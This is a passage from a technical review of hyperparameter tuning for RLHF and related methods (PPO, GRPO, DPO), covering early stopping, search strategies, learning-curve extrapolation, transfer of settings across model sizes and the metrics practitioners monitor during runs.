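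Stopping runs early works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. The safest runs to stop are those that have already collapsed. Khatri and colleagues found that the truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the length cap, was a good warning sign of instability. With 768 responses per step, runs with a rate of 10% to 15% typically became unstable, and their performance did not recover without intervention. In the stable runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. Runs with larger batches stayed stable at rates up to about 7% because enough complete responses remained.

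However, a short test can't rule out a later collapse. Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while variants with DAPO's clipping, higher numerical precision or a different loss lasted for about 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 GPU-hours, respectively. All four would have passed a 3,000-GPU-hour test. Several runs with GSPO, which clips whole responses, also diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

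Stopping runs early can also reject good settings. In Singhal and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training, as the penalty pulled the policy back toward its starting point. A rule that stops any run above a fixed KL limit might therefore end runs whose KL would later have fallen below it. The limit needs to be well above the peak KL of good runs.

Branching several runs from one checkpoint also saves compute, and Jia and colleagues did this to test adaptive clipping. If eight runs share the first 60% of training, they use as much compute as 3.8 full runs instead of 8. Branching suits settings that matter mainly late in training, but it can't show how a setting would have changed the shared part.

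### Choosing which settings to try

A grid tests few values of each setting. With three settings and three values of each, it takes 27 runs but tries only three learning rates. Drawing the settings at random from the same ranges would try 27 different learning rates in the same number of runs. This helps when one setting matters much more than the others, because most runs in a grid repeat a value of that setting.

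Bayesian search uses the results so far to choose the next run. It fits a statistical model that predicts a score $\mu$ for each untried setting and an uncertainty $u$ for that prediction. A common rule then picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $s^*$:

$$\mathrm{EI}=(\mu-s^*)\,\Phi(z)+u\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-s^*}{u}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 60. A setting with a predicted score of 61 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.08. A setting with a predicted score of 59 and an uncertainty of 4 has an expected improvement of 1.15, so the search tries the second setting, even though it will probably score lower, because it could score much higher.

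Three things make Bayesian search harder for RLHF than the formula suggests. First, a lucky seed can make a region of the search space look better than it is, so the statistical model has to allow for noise. Second, the usual statistical models assume that scores change smoothly, whereas an RLHF run can go from healthy to useless when the learning rate doubles. Third, the search is sequential, and 27 runs of 16 hours each take 18 days one after another, compared with a little over three days if six run at a time. Developers can search in small batches, but then they have fewer earlier results to guide each choice of settings. The tuning efforts in this section all used grids or staged tests, so they offer no evidence on how much Bayesian search would save.

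Testing one change at a time takes much less compute than a full grid. Khatri and colleagues first tested design choices separately, in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Testing seven choices this way takes eight runs, including one of the complete recipe, for a total of 128,000 GPU-hours. Trying every combination of seven yes-or-no choices would take 128 runs and about 2 million GPU-hours.

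Testing one change at a time can mislead when choices interact. On an 8-billion-parameter model, computing the final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces mismatches between the sampling and training software, raised the estimated best pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 when added to the baseline. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference on the same model. It did help the larger mixture-of-experts model, so it stayed in the recipe.

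A method with fewer sensitive settings needs a smaller sweep. Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO's clipped loss with CISPO, which caps the importance ratio used as a weight instead of setting the token's gradient to zero. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave no significant difference in performance. With DAPO's loss, the final pass rate rose with the upper clip limit up to an optimum and then fell. Dropping a setting with three values from a grid cuts the number of runs by two thirds.

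### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Khatri and colleagues went beyond stopping runs early and tried to predict where each one would end. They describe the pass rate on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

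They measured the pass rate every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 responses to each. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, because the pass rate climbs quickly there and does not follow the curve. They fitted $B$ for each combination of 71 possible ceilings and 100 possible midpoints and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. At 768 responses per step, the policy writes 76,800 training responses between evaluations, and each evaluation adds 16,000 more, or 21%.

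A power law, the main alternative to the sigmoid curve, did much worse. When fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, it predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved, but the actual pass rate leveled off near 0.65. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law predicted a ceiling of 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 in both cases.

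Khatri and colleagues report that the extended runs followed the predicted curves closely. They typically fitted a curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours or from 50,000 to 100,000. Their longest extrapolation, for the mixture-of-experts model, went from 16,000 to 45,000. They give no numerical error for the predicted endpoints. Their margin of error for the estimated ceiling is 0.02, which is at least as large as most of the differences they found when they undid choices in the finished recipe.

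The fitted curves also show that early rankings can be badly wrong. The table compares the usual run with a run that used a larger batch and another that allowed longer responses.

| Run | $C_{\text{mid}}$ | $B$ | Ceiling | Share of eventual gain at 4,000 GPU-hours | At 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 responses, 14,000-token limit | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 70% | 97% |
| 2,048 responses, 14,000-token limit | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 15% | 66% |
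| 768 responses, 32,000-token limit | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 12% | 66% |

A test at 4,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both runs with higher ceilings. If all three runs started from the same pass rate, somewhere between 0 and 0.4, the curve for the larger batch overtakes the usual run's between about 30,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours, and the curve for longer responses does so between about 28,000 and 50,000. Neither change would help a developer who plans to stop at 16,000 GPU-hours, so the best setting depends on the final budget.

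Fitting a curve to a short run doesn't fully solve this problem. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

$$R(C)-R_0\approx(A-R_0)\Big(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\Big)^{B}$$

A high ceiling with a late midpoint then gives the same early curve as a low ceiling with an earlier one, so the fit can't estimate a run's ceiling well until the run nears its midpoint. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the usual run has passed its midpoint, but the other two are little more than a third of the way to theirs.

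The curve can only rise toward a ceiling, so it can't predict a collapse. It also fits RLHF with a learned reward poorly, because true quality there typically rises and then falls as the policy drifts. Gao and colleagues' curve, which can fall, would be a better starting point in that setting, but it needs an independent measure of quality throughout the run.

### Comparing methods that had different tuning budgets

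Limited budgets also affect comparisons between methods, because researchers usually know their own method's settings well and have less time to tune the baseline's. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative to PPO that relabels a model's mistakes. A wrong answer becomes a training example for the instruction to give a wrong answer, and the model learns from it by ordinary supervised training. On 12 reasoning tasks, their method averaged 67.7%, against 34.7% for PPO.

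They tuned PPO on one of the 12 tasks, using a grid of four learning rates and four starting values of β, and used the best combination on all of them. The search took 16 runs, instead of the 192 that a separate grid for each task would have needed. The best learning rate, $10^{-4}$, was the lowest in the grid, which went up to 0.1, but it is still seven times the highest rate in the published lists of PPO settings. PPO trained only two of the model's layers, which may allow higher rates, but a best value at the edge of the grid suggests that the grid started too high. If the three higher rates were unusable, the search effectively compared four values of β at a single learning rate.

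The results support this suspicion. On five of the 12 tasks, PPO scored no better than the model before any training. This looks more like a failure to train than the limit of what PPO can do, so the 33-point gap is weak evidence of how well-tuned PPO would compare. The paper describes no search for the new method's own settings, though they mattered. On a shape-recognition task, removing the method's entropy term cut accuracy from 90.3% to 47.2%. The other baseline, which trains only on correct answers, used the new method's settings without tuning of its own.

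In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this inequality by giving every method a grid of the same size. They compared 17 methods using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summarization and Anthropic's dialogue data. For summarization they used two kinds of reward, a learned model and a rule based on word overlap with a length penalty. Each method had three settings with three values each. All methods shared the learning rate ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$) and the weight of the KL term (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). They chose the third setting for each method after consulting its inventors, such as the group size for GRPO and the sampling temperature for PPO. The study took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, or under 9 TPU-hours per run.

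They picked each method's best runs by reward and word overlap with reference summaries. A Gemma judge then compared those runs' responses with the supervised model's on 200 prompts. The table shows how often judges of two sizes preferred the trained model, for six of the methods. REINFORCE is plain policy gradient, and identity preference optimization (IPO) is related to DPO. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several responses.

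| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

The rankings changed more with the task than with the judge. IPO tied for first on summaries with the smaller judge but ranked 13th of the 18 methods in the results table on dialogue, where it lost to the supervised model slightly more often than it won. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless list it among the consistent top performers. With 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the order of the top few methods on each task is uncertain. The judge is also right only about 70% of the time.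 If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of 80% would appear as 62%, and real differences between methods would look smaller.

The paper publishes only the winning settings, so readers can't tell how the ranking would change if every method used the same learning rate or a slightly worse one. The grid also seems badly placed. About two thirds of the winning settings used $10^{-7}$, the lowest learning rate, and none of the listed ones used the highest, so some methods might have done better at a still lower rate. Nine winning settings used $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not in the stated grid, so some methods apparently had extra values to choose from.

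Spangher and colleagues conclude that the best KL weights tend to be low, but the settings listed for 16 of the methods don't support this. Across the three experiments, the winning settings used a weight of 0.05 in 17 cases, 0.1 in 16 and 0.3 in 15. Either the best weight depends on the method, or the weight mattered so little that noise determined which one won.

Giving each method the same number of runs also doesn't quite tune them equally. The PPO grid left out the clip range, the batch size and the number of passes, so a poor value for any of these could have held PPO back. Picking the best of 27 runs also favors methods whose results vary more between seeds, because luck can raise their best score further. Rerunning each method's winner with three new seeds would remove that advantage. This would take 153 runs across the 17 methods and three experiments, less than 5% of the runs already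 made.

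## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Large runs leave little compute for sweeps, so developers would like to tune on a small model and reuse the best settings on a large one. Much research supports this practice in pretraining. In RLHF, developers often reuse settings across model sizes, but few have measured how much performance they lose by doing so.

### What maximal update parametrization rescales

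The best-known method for carrying settings from small models to large ones in pretraining is maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and Hu derived. It deals with a network's width $n$, the number of values that represent each token inside the model.

A hidden layer computes each output as a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, and if all these changes push an output in the same direction, the output changes by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. At the same learning rate, one step therefore changes the outputs up to four times as much in a model four times as wide, so the right rate for hidden layers falls roughly as $1/n$. An embedding layer looks up one stored vector per token instead of summing over inputs, so its rate can stay the same.

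Ordinary training uses one learning rate for the whole model, so lowering it to suit a wider model's hidden layers also slows down the embedding layer. μP gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, write the two schemes in a common form, where $d$ is the width of one attention head.

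| Quantity | Standard scheme | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden layers | falls as $1/n$ | falls as $1/n$ |
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | falls as $1/n$ | constant |
| Learning rate of normalization layers | falls as $1/n$ | constant |
| Initial variance of the last layer's weights | falls as $1/n$ | falls as $1/n^2$ |
| Divisor of the attention scores | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ |

With μP, the developer chooses one base learning rate, and its rules convert that into a rate for each layer so that a step changes the activations by about the same amount at every width. Narrow and wide models then learn in similar ways, so the best base rate for one should be close to the best for the other.

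The derivation assumes that the number of training steps and the size of the dataset stay fixed as the width grows without limit, and that weight updates align fully with the activations. Real training violates these assumptions, but μP still carries learning rates across widths fairly well. To find out why, Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four differences in the table. The embedding layer's learning rate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Raising that rate in the standard scheme removed the training instabilities, and lowering it in μP brought them back.

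μP covers only width, and later work has extended it to depth. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, show that the best learning rate also moves with batch size and training length. They correct for both with

$$\eta_{\text{large}}=\eta_{\text{small}}\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

where $m_B$ is the ratio of the two batch sizes and $m_D$ the ratio of the total amounts of training data. A batch four times larger calls for double the rate, and four times more data at the same batch size calls for half. With these corrections, they tuned a model of 50 million parameters and used the settings directly in a run with about 600 times the compute. Tuning each part of the small model separately, instead of using one set of values for the whole model, still made the large run 1.32 times faster.

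### Why training on a reward is different

The argument for μP assumes random initial weights whose size the developer controls. RLHF starts from pretrained weights, so the rule for initial variance no longer applies. The embedding layer is also mostly trained already, and LoRA usually keeps it fixed. The change that mattered most in pretraining may therefore help little in RLHF, though none of the experiments below tested this.

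Models of different sizes also start with different abilities. Suppose a small model passes each prompt 10% of the time and a larger one 50%. Under GRPO, far more of the small model's groups consist entirely of failures and provide no learning signal. The two models then differ in gradient noise, and so in their best learning rate, for reasons unrelated to width.

Third, if the reward model grows along with the policy, its accuracy and the scale of its scores change, and the effect of β depends on that scale. Finally, the goal of a pretraining sweep is the lowest loss, which is also what training minimizes. In RLHF with a learned reward, true quality rises and then falls as the policy drifts from its starting point, so the best setting depends on where the particular reward model stops being reliable.

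### Learning rates from 1 to 175 billion parameters

The most cited evidence that a learning rate can carry over is the summarization work of Huang and colleagues, who used $3\times10^{-6}$ with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Quality improved with size, although two of the four runs at the smallest size failed. They tried no other rates, so $3\times10^{-6}$ worked at each size but may not have been the best choice.

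The three Pythia models tested also cover a narrow range of widths (2,048, 2,560 and 4,096). The largest has seven times the parameters of the smallest but only twice the width. If the best learning rate were inversely proportional to width, it would halve over this range, and a single intermediate value could be acceptable at every size.

Stiennon and colleagues lowered the learning rate with model size in the original work, from $1.5\times10^{-5}$ at 1.3 billion parameters to $7\times10^{-6}$ at 6.7 billion, a factor of 2.1. GPT-3 models of those sizes differ in width by a factor of two, which matches the $1/n$ rule for width $n$. But the larger model also had half the batch size, and the square-root correction for that would lower the rate by another factor of 1.4, for a combined prediction of 2.8. These rates came partly from extrapolation, so they can't confirm a rule.

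InstructGPT's learning-rate scan is a better test of the $1/n$ rule. Without pretraining updates, every run above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged at both 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. The rates were probably close enough together to show a drop if the limit had halved when width doubled. The two low rates OpenAI tried at 175 billion parameters can't extend the comparison to that size.

Gan and colleagues' web agents provide a small test of whether GRPO learning rates carry over between model sizes. With page text as input, the same learning rates damaged both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. With screenshots, the 4-billion-parameter model's best rate, $10^{-5}$, made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse than before training.

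Çağatan and Akgün found that the KL divergence a policy could tolerate carried over poorly between model sizes. In their runs with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, a divergence that did little harm at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters came with severe overoptimization at 2.8 billion. They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, which rewards the policy for being more certain. At 1 billion parameters, this prevented overoptimization even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the entropy bonus had failed. At 2.8 billion, small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones led to overoptimization again. Tests on the smallest model alone would have suggested that the method worked, although each result comes from a single seed.

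None of these PPO, GRPO and related policy-gradient studies directly tested whether settings transfer from small models to large ones. Such a test would sweep a setting at three or more model sizes, with several seeds and the same reward, and measure how much performance the large model loses by using the small model's best value. Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves extrapolate to longer training of the same model, not to larger models.

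### β and the pretraining mix

There is reason to expect β to carry over better than the learning rate. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, reward and β appear only as a ratio, and policy size does not appear. If policies of different sizes train against the same reward model, the same β should suit them about equally well. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely moved the point of peak quality, which is consistent with this.

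For InstructGPT, OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a β of 0.02 for all three policy sizes. It also gave the pretraining updates a weight of 27.8 at every size, although it chose that value from tests on only the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger models' slightly lower ratings on customers' prompts may mean that they needed a smaller weight, but the paper reports no separate sweep for them.

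Meta reportedly set β to 0.01 for its Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. This is weak evidence that larger policies need a weaker penalty, because a factor of two is small compared with the differences that reward scale can cause, and no larger than the range of 0.01 to 0.02 in which InstructGPT's β did best.

It is less clear whether β carries over when the reward model changes along with the policy. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the policy drifted more at 6.9 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion under the same β, because the larger reward model's scores were more spread out. To keep the penalty equally strong across sizes, a developer would have to rescale either the rewards or β.

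### A sweep of DPO at five sizes

In the most thorough test of transfer in preference training, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 258,622 preference pairs, for about 2,030 steps each. They tried the same grid of three learning rates (1, 2 and $4\times10^{-6}$) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) at every size, and added settings where the best rate seemed to lie outside the grid. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks, with another language model as judge, and on seven automatically scored tests, such as math and multiple-choice questions.

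At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings in a 16-setting grid were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO's total gain over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

The table shows the model's width and the learning rate of the best configuration at each size. An asterisk marks a value at the edge of the tested range, so the true optimum may lie outside that range.

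| Model | Width | Best for all eleven benchmarks | Best for chat | Best for automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,024 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$* | $4\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1.7B | 2,048 | $8\times10^{-6}$* | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$* |
| 4B | 2,560 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$* | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 8B | 4,096 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$* | $4\times10^{-6}$* |
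| 14B | 5,120 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$* |

The $1/n$ rule does not explain this pattern. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the width grows by a factor of 2.5, but the best rate over all benchmarks falls by a factor of 20. For chat, the rate drops tenfold between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the width grows by only a quarter. For the automatically scored tests, the best rate is the same at 14 billion parameters as at 0.6 billion.

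Mahadik and colleagues also compared how the nine shared settings ranked on each model, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings correlated positively between the two smallest models (0.70) and among the three larger ones (0.48 to 0.82). All six correlations between the two groups were negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

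A single shift in the best rate produces all six negative correlations. On chat, the small models did best at or above the top of the shared range and the large ones below the bottom of it, so within the range the small models improve as the rate rises and the large ones get worse. With nine settings, a correlation has to be around 0.7 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and each setting had only one training seed. The agreement among the larger models is even less reliable. Over all eleven benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 between 4 and 8 billion parameters, 0.23 between 4 and 14 billion, and −0.02 between 8 and 14 billion.

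Regret measures how much performance is lost when the best of the nine hyperparameter settings at one model size, judged over all benchmarks, is used at another size. It is 0 if that setting is also the best of the nine at the new size and 1 if it is the worst.

- From 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, regret was 0.
- From 1.7 to 4 billion, it was 0.997.
- From 0.6 to 8 billion, it was only 0.287.
- From 4 to 14 billion, it was 0.784, against 0.251 in the other direction.

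The two smallest models did best with the same setting, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-6}$ and β = 0.01. That setting was nearly the worst of the nine at 4 billion parameters but decent at 8 billion. The best setting at 4 billion had the same β and half the learning rate, so doubling the rate changed the result from the best to nearly the worst. This could be a stability limit like the ones in PPO and GRPO, but then it is odd that the 8-billion-parameter model did reasonably well at the same rate. Repeating the runs with different seeds would help distinguish a real limit from an unlucky run.

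Some of the regrets also look inconsistent. The paper lists the same best setting from the shared grid for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but gives regrets of 0.028 and 0.251 for moving it to the 4-billion-parameter model. The two calculations probably scored the settings slightly differently, and the exact values are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Changing the data mattered as much as changing the model size. On UltraFeedback, a smaller set of preference pairs, the best rate over all benchmarks was the highest in the grid, $4\times10^{-6}$, at all five sizes. Reusing the best rate from the first dataset on UltraFeedback gave regrets of 0, 0.25, 0.67, 1 and 1 from the smallest model to the largest. Shorter training may be part of the reason. The UltraFeedback runs lasted about 470 steps, and under the square-root rule a run 4.3 times shorter needs about twice the rate.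 But the best rate at 8 and 14 billion parameters rose at least fourfold within the shared grid, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

A short sweep on the target model did better than a full sweep on a smaller one. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that ranked first after 600 steps, about 30% of a run, was also best at the end. The correlation between the rankings at 600 steps and the final rankings was 0.85 at 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.63 at 14 billion. Based on the study's compute figures, nine 600-step runs at 14 billion parameters would take about 450 GPU-hours of training, compared with about 210 for nine complete runs at 0.6 billion.

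Unlike policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, DPO has no rollouts or separate reward model, both of which can change with model size in RLHF. If settings transfer poorly even without them, there is little reason to expect better transfer with PPO or GRPO, though the DPO results can't show how much the best values would change.

### Scaling laws for agents that play games

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind fitted the relationship between compute and the best settings for reinforcement learning itself, though not with language models. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. They used A2C, an older relative of PPO that also learns a value model but has no clipping.

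They tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes with four network sizes at each of seven compute budgets, from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Because which setting comes first can depend on chance, they bootstrapped over the seeds and fitted their curves to every setting that came first in at least one resample. The fitted laws have the form $aC^{k}$, where $C$ is the compute budget.

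| | Exponent, Starpilot | Exponent, Craftax | Effect of 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best batch size | 0.39 | 0.26 | 15 and 6 times larger |
| Best learning rate | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.85 and 0.57 times as large |
| Best model size (compute per game frame) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 21 and 19 times larger |

The learning rate changed little with budget, and the sign of its small trend in Craftax is uncertain. The exponent is negative in the paper's summary of fitted values but described as positive in the text. The description in the text is of a fit to budgets up to $10^{16}$, while the summary seems to come from a later fit that also included $10^{17}$, so the added data may have changed the sign.

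Zheng and colleagues fitted the laws to budgets up to $10^{16}$ and used them to predict the settings for $10^{17}$. The predicted settings scored almost as well as the best in the grid, with 32.0 against 32.3 in Starpilot and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' square-root rule helps explain the flat learning rate. More compute went into both larger batches, which raise the best rate, and more training data, which lowers it. With the fitted exponents, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a predicted exponent of about −0.09 in Starpilot and −0.16 in Craftax. The observed exponents are also negative but closer to zero. The larger networks were also wider, which should have lowered the best rate further, but the fits don't show this effect.

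These results apply to language models only loosely, because the networks started from random weights and had no reference model, KL penalty or learned reward. In Craftax, a smaller network also beat a larger one at $3\times10^{14}$ operations, even though the larger one was ahead at $10^{14}$ and again at $10^{15}$. The researchers think the agents were trading skill at fighting enemies for skill at finding the way to the next level, a change that needs no extra capacity. A sweep in that range would have been a misleading guide to larger budgets.

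The growth in batch size is the part most likely to carry over, because larger batches also worked better at larger compute budgets in Khatri and colleagues' math runs.

### How small a stand-in can be

Small models may be harder to tune than large ones, which would make them awkward stand-ins. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly drawn settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such setting, a developer would need about 37 random draws at the smaller size but only 10 at the larger. The usual relationship between model size and loss did not appear with 4 or 16 settings per size, and estimating it accurately took 256.

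This suggests spending more runs on the small model than on the large one, which is practical because each small run takes little compute. It also suggests that precise transfer of settings matters less as models grow. When Lourie and colleagues tried to model how the loss depends on the settings at different scales, a model that ignored scale was already a strong baseline. The DPO results are less reassuring, since a poor choice at 4 billion parameters erased the whole benefit of training. Pretraining from scratch tolerates poor settings in ways that a short run on a pretrained model may not.

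Sweeps on very small models may also be hard to measure reliably. In the DPO sweep, the correlation between two judge models' rankings of the nine settings was 0.90 to 0.98 at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion. Mahadik and colleagues suspect that responses from such a small model differ too little for a judge to tell them apart. If so, the rankings at that size mostly reflect noise.

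A small reward model causes a similar problem. On one batch of human comparisons, the 1-billion-parameter reward models of Huang and colleagues picked the response people preferred 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, and the 6.9-billion-parameter ones did so 65.3% of the time. If β or the learning rate is tuned with the smaller reward model, it is tuned to different errors from those in the final run. A developer can avoid this by shrinking only the policy and keeping the full-size reward model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's smallest policy. Scoring is a small part of the compute in PPO with four passes, so a reward model seven times the policy's size would add only about 15% to an iteration, by the same rough count of forward and backward passes as before.

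## How practitioners tune a run

Few projects can afford to sweep every setting in full-size runs. Developers usually change settings in a customary order and use a few logged metrics to decide what to change next.

### The usual order

1. Start from a published configuration that uses the same algorithm, the same kind of reward and a model of similar size.
2. Check the reward and the length cap before training.
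3. Raise the learning rate until a run becomes unstable, then step back.
4. Adjust β if the reward comes from a learned model, or the upper clip limit if responses become too alike.
5. Enlarge the batch with whatever compute remains.

The checks in step 2 need only a few hundred responses from the starting model. Verma warns that if a reward function returns nothing for a malformed answer, the missing reward can silently count as 0. A loose answer extractor can also hide truncation by picking up an intermediate number. He recommends using a strict extractor and logging how often it finds an answer. With a learned reward, a developer can use the same responses to measure the average and spread of its scores, which are needed to choose β.

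Verma also advises using reinforcement learning only on tasks where the starting model succeeds 20% to 80% of the time. In groups of eight, 17% of groups carry no reward signal at a pass rate of 20% or 80%, compared with 66% at a pass rate of 5%. This range is not a hard limit, since Xu and colleagues' PPO runs improved on CodeContest, where the starting model solved 0.9% of problems in ten attempts.

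Developers look for the highest stable learning rate because rollouts take the same compute at any rate. This suits verifiable rewards better than learned ones, because with a learned reward a higher rate also makes the policy pass its peak in true quality sooner. Near the stability limit, chance can decide the outcome, as it did for Gan and colleagues' web agents, so a rate two or three times lower is safer.

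Tuning the batch size last is the weakest part of the order. Changing it changes the best learning rate, so the result of step 3 may no longer hold. It makes more sense to fix the batch size at the largest the final run can support and tune the other settings around it.

Verma's rule of changing one setting per run makes a failure easier to trace, but it can miss interactions between settings. The learning rate and β both affect how far the policy drifts, so it is worth tuning them together on a small grid.

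### What to watch during a run

| Signal | What a change usually means | Usual response | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per update | Rising: each batch moves the policy further | Lower the learning rate or take fewer steps per batch | Some experiments |
| Total KL divergence | Rising while held-out quality falls: overoptimization | Raise β or stop earlier | Strong for learned rewards, weak for verifiable ones |
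| Clip fraction | Rising: more tokens leave the clip range | Lower the learning rate | Mostly habit |
| Entropy | Falling fast: responses become alike | Raise the upper clip limit or the temperature | Mixed |
| Truncation rate | Rising: the policy rambles, or the cap is too tight | Read samples, then lower the rate or raise the cap | Good for verifiable rewards |
| Groups with identical rewards | Rising: prompts are too easy or too hard | Change the prompts | Clear arithmetic, mixed results for the remedies |
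| Held-out quality | The policy is getting better or worse | Continue, stop or go back to a checkpoint | Strong |

Verma warns that a training loss near zero does not show that a GRPO run has converged, because the advantages average to zero within each group. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, replacing uninformative groups raised the training objective but not accuracy.

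Developers who remove the KL penalty usually also lose total KL divergence from their logs, and with it their measure of drift. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in its TRL library, notes that TRL logs this value only if β is nonzero. In verl, another open training library, the reference model loads only when a KL penalty is on. A β of about $10^{-6}$ would restore the measurement in TRL while hardly affecting training. By the earlier rough count of forward and backward passes, the reference model would add about 7% to the compute for GRPO with an answer checker.

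Hugging Face's list of metrics logged by TRL does not include KL divergence per update, so users have to compute it themselves. The best evidence for monitoring it comes from Çağatan and Akgün, who found that it stayed bounded in stable runs and grew in overoptimized ones. They did not test whether lowering the learning rate when it grew would have stopped the overoptimization.

The clip fraction is easy to misread. TRL logs the share of truncated responses as "clipped_ratio" and the share of clipped tokens under "clip_ratio". With TRL's default of one update per batch, the token ratios are all 1, so the clip fraction is zero however large the update is. Lowering the learning rate isn't necessarily the right response to a rising clip fraction. In *Comparative Analysis*, adding an entropy bonus to PPO raised both the clip fraction and the KL divergence and lowered accuracy over 520 steps,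 and the remedy was to remove the bonus.

Entropy is harder to interpret with learned rewards because it can rise or fall when a run goes wrong. It grew in Çağatan and Akgün's overoptimized runs, but Zheng, Dou and colleagues found that collapsed PPO policies wrote longer responses and assigned higher probability to each token they chose. Verma offers a sensible rule that low entropy is harmless as long as held-out results and the spread of rewards are still improving.

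The truncation rate is more useful than the average response length, because Khatri and colleagues found that it gave warning of instability. The average can also fall for a bad reason. In *Comparative Analysis*, GRPO with a small β produced short answers that sometimes contained no reasoning but still earned the reward.

A developer also needs the spread of rewards within each group, because the spread over the whole batch can look normal even when most groups are uninformative. TRL reports the batch-wide spread and the fraction of samples whose group has zero spread, and the second is more useful here.

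Held-out quality should decide between settings, but TRL runs no evaluation during training unless the developer turns it on. The evaluation settings also matter:

- **Length cap.** *Comparative Analysis* tested one 950-million-parameter model on a set of 500 math problems with several caps. It scored 52.2% at 2,500 tokens and 73.4% at 16,000.
- **Sampling.** verl validates with greedy decoding by default but trains on responses sampled at a temperature of 1. The two can give quite different scores, as they did for Gan and colleagues' starting model.
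- **Test size.** Verma found that the ranking of his runs changed when he expanded a test from 36 questions to 500. At a 50% score, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500.

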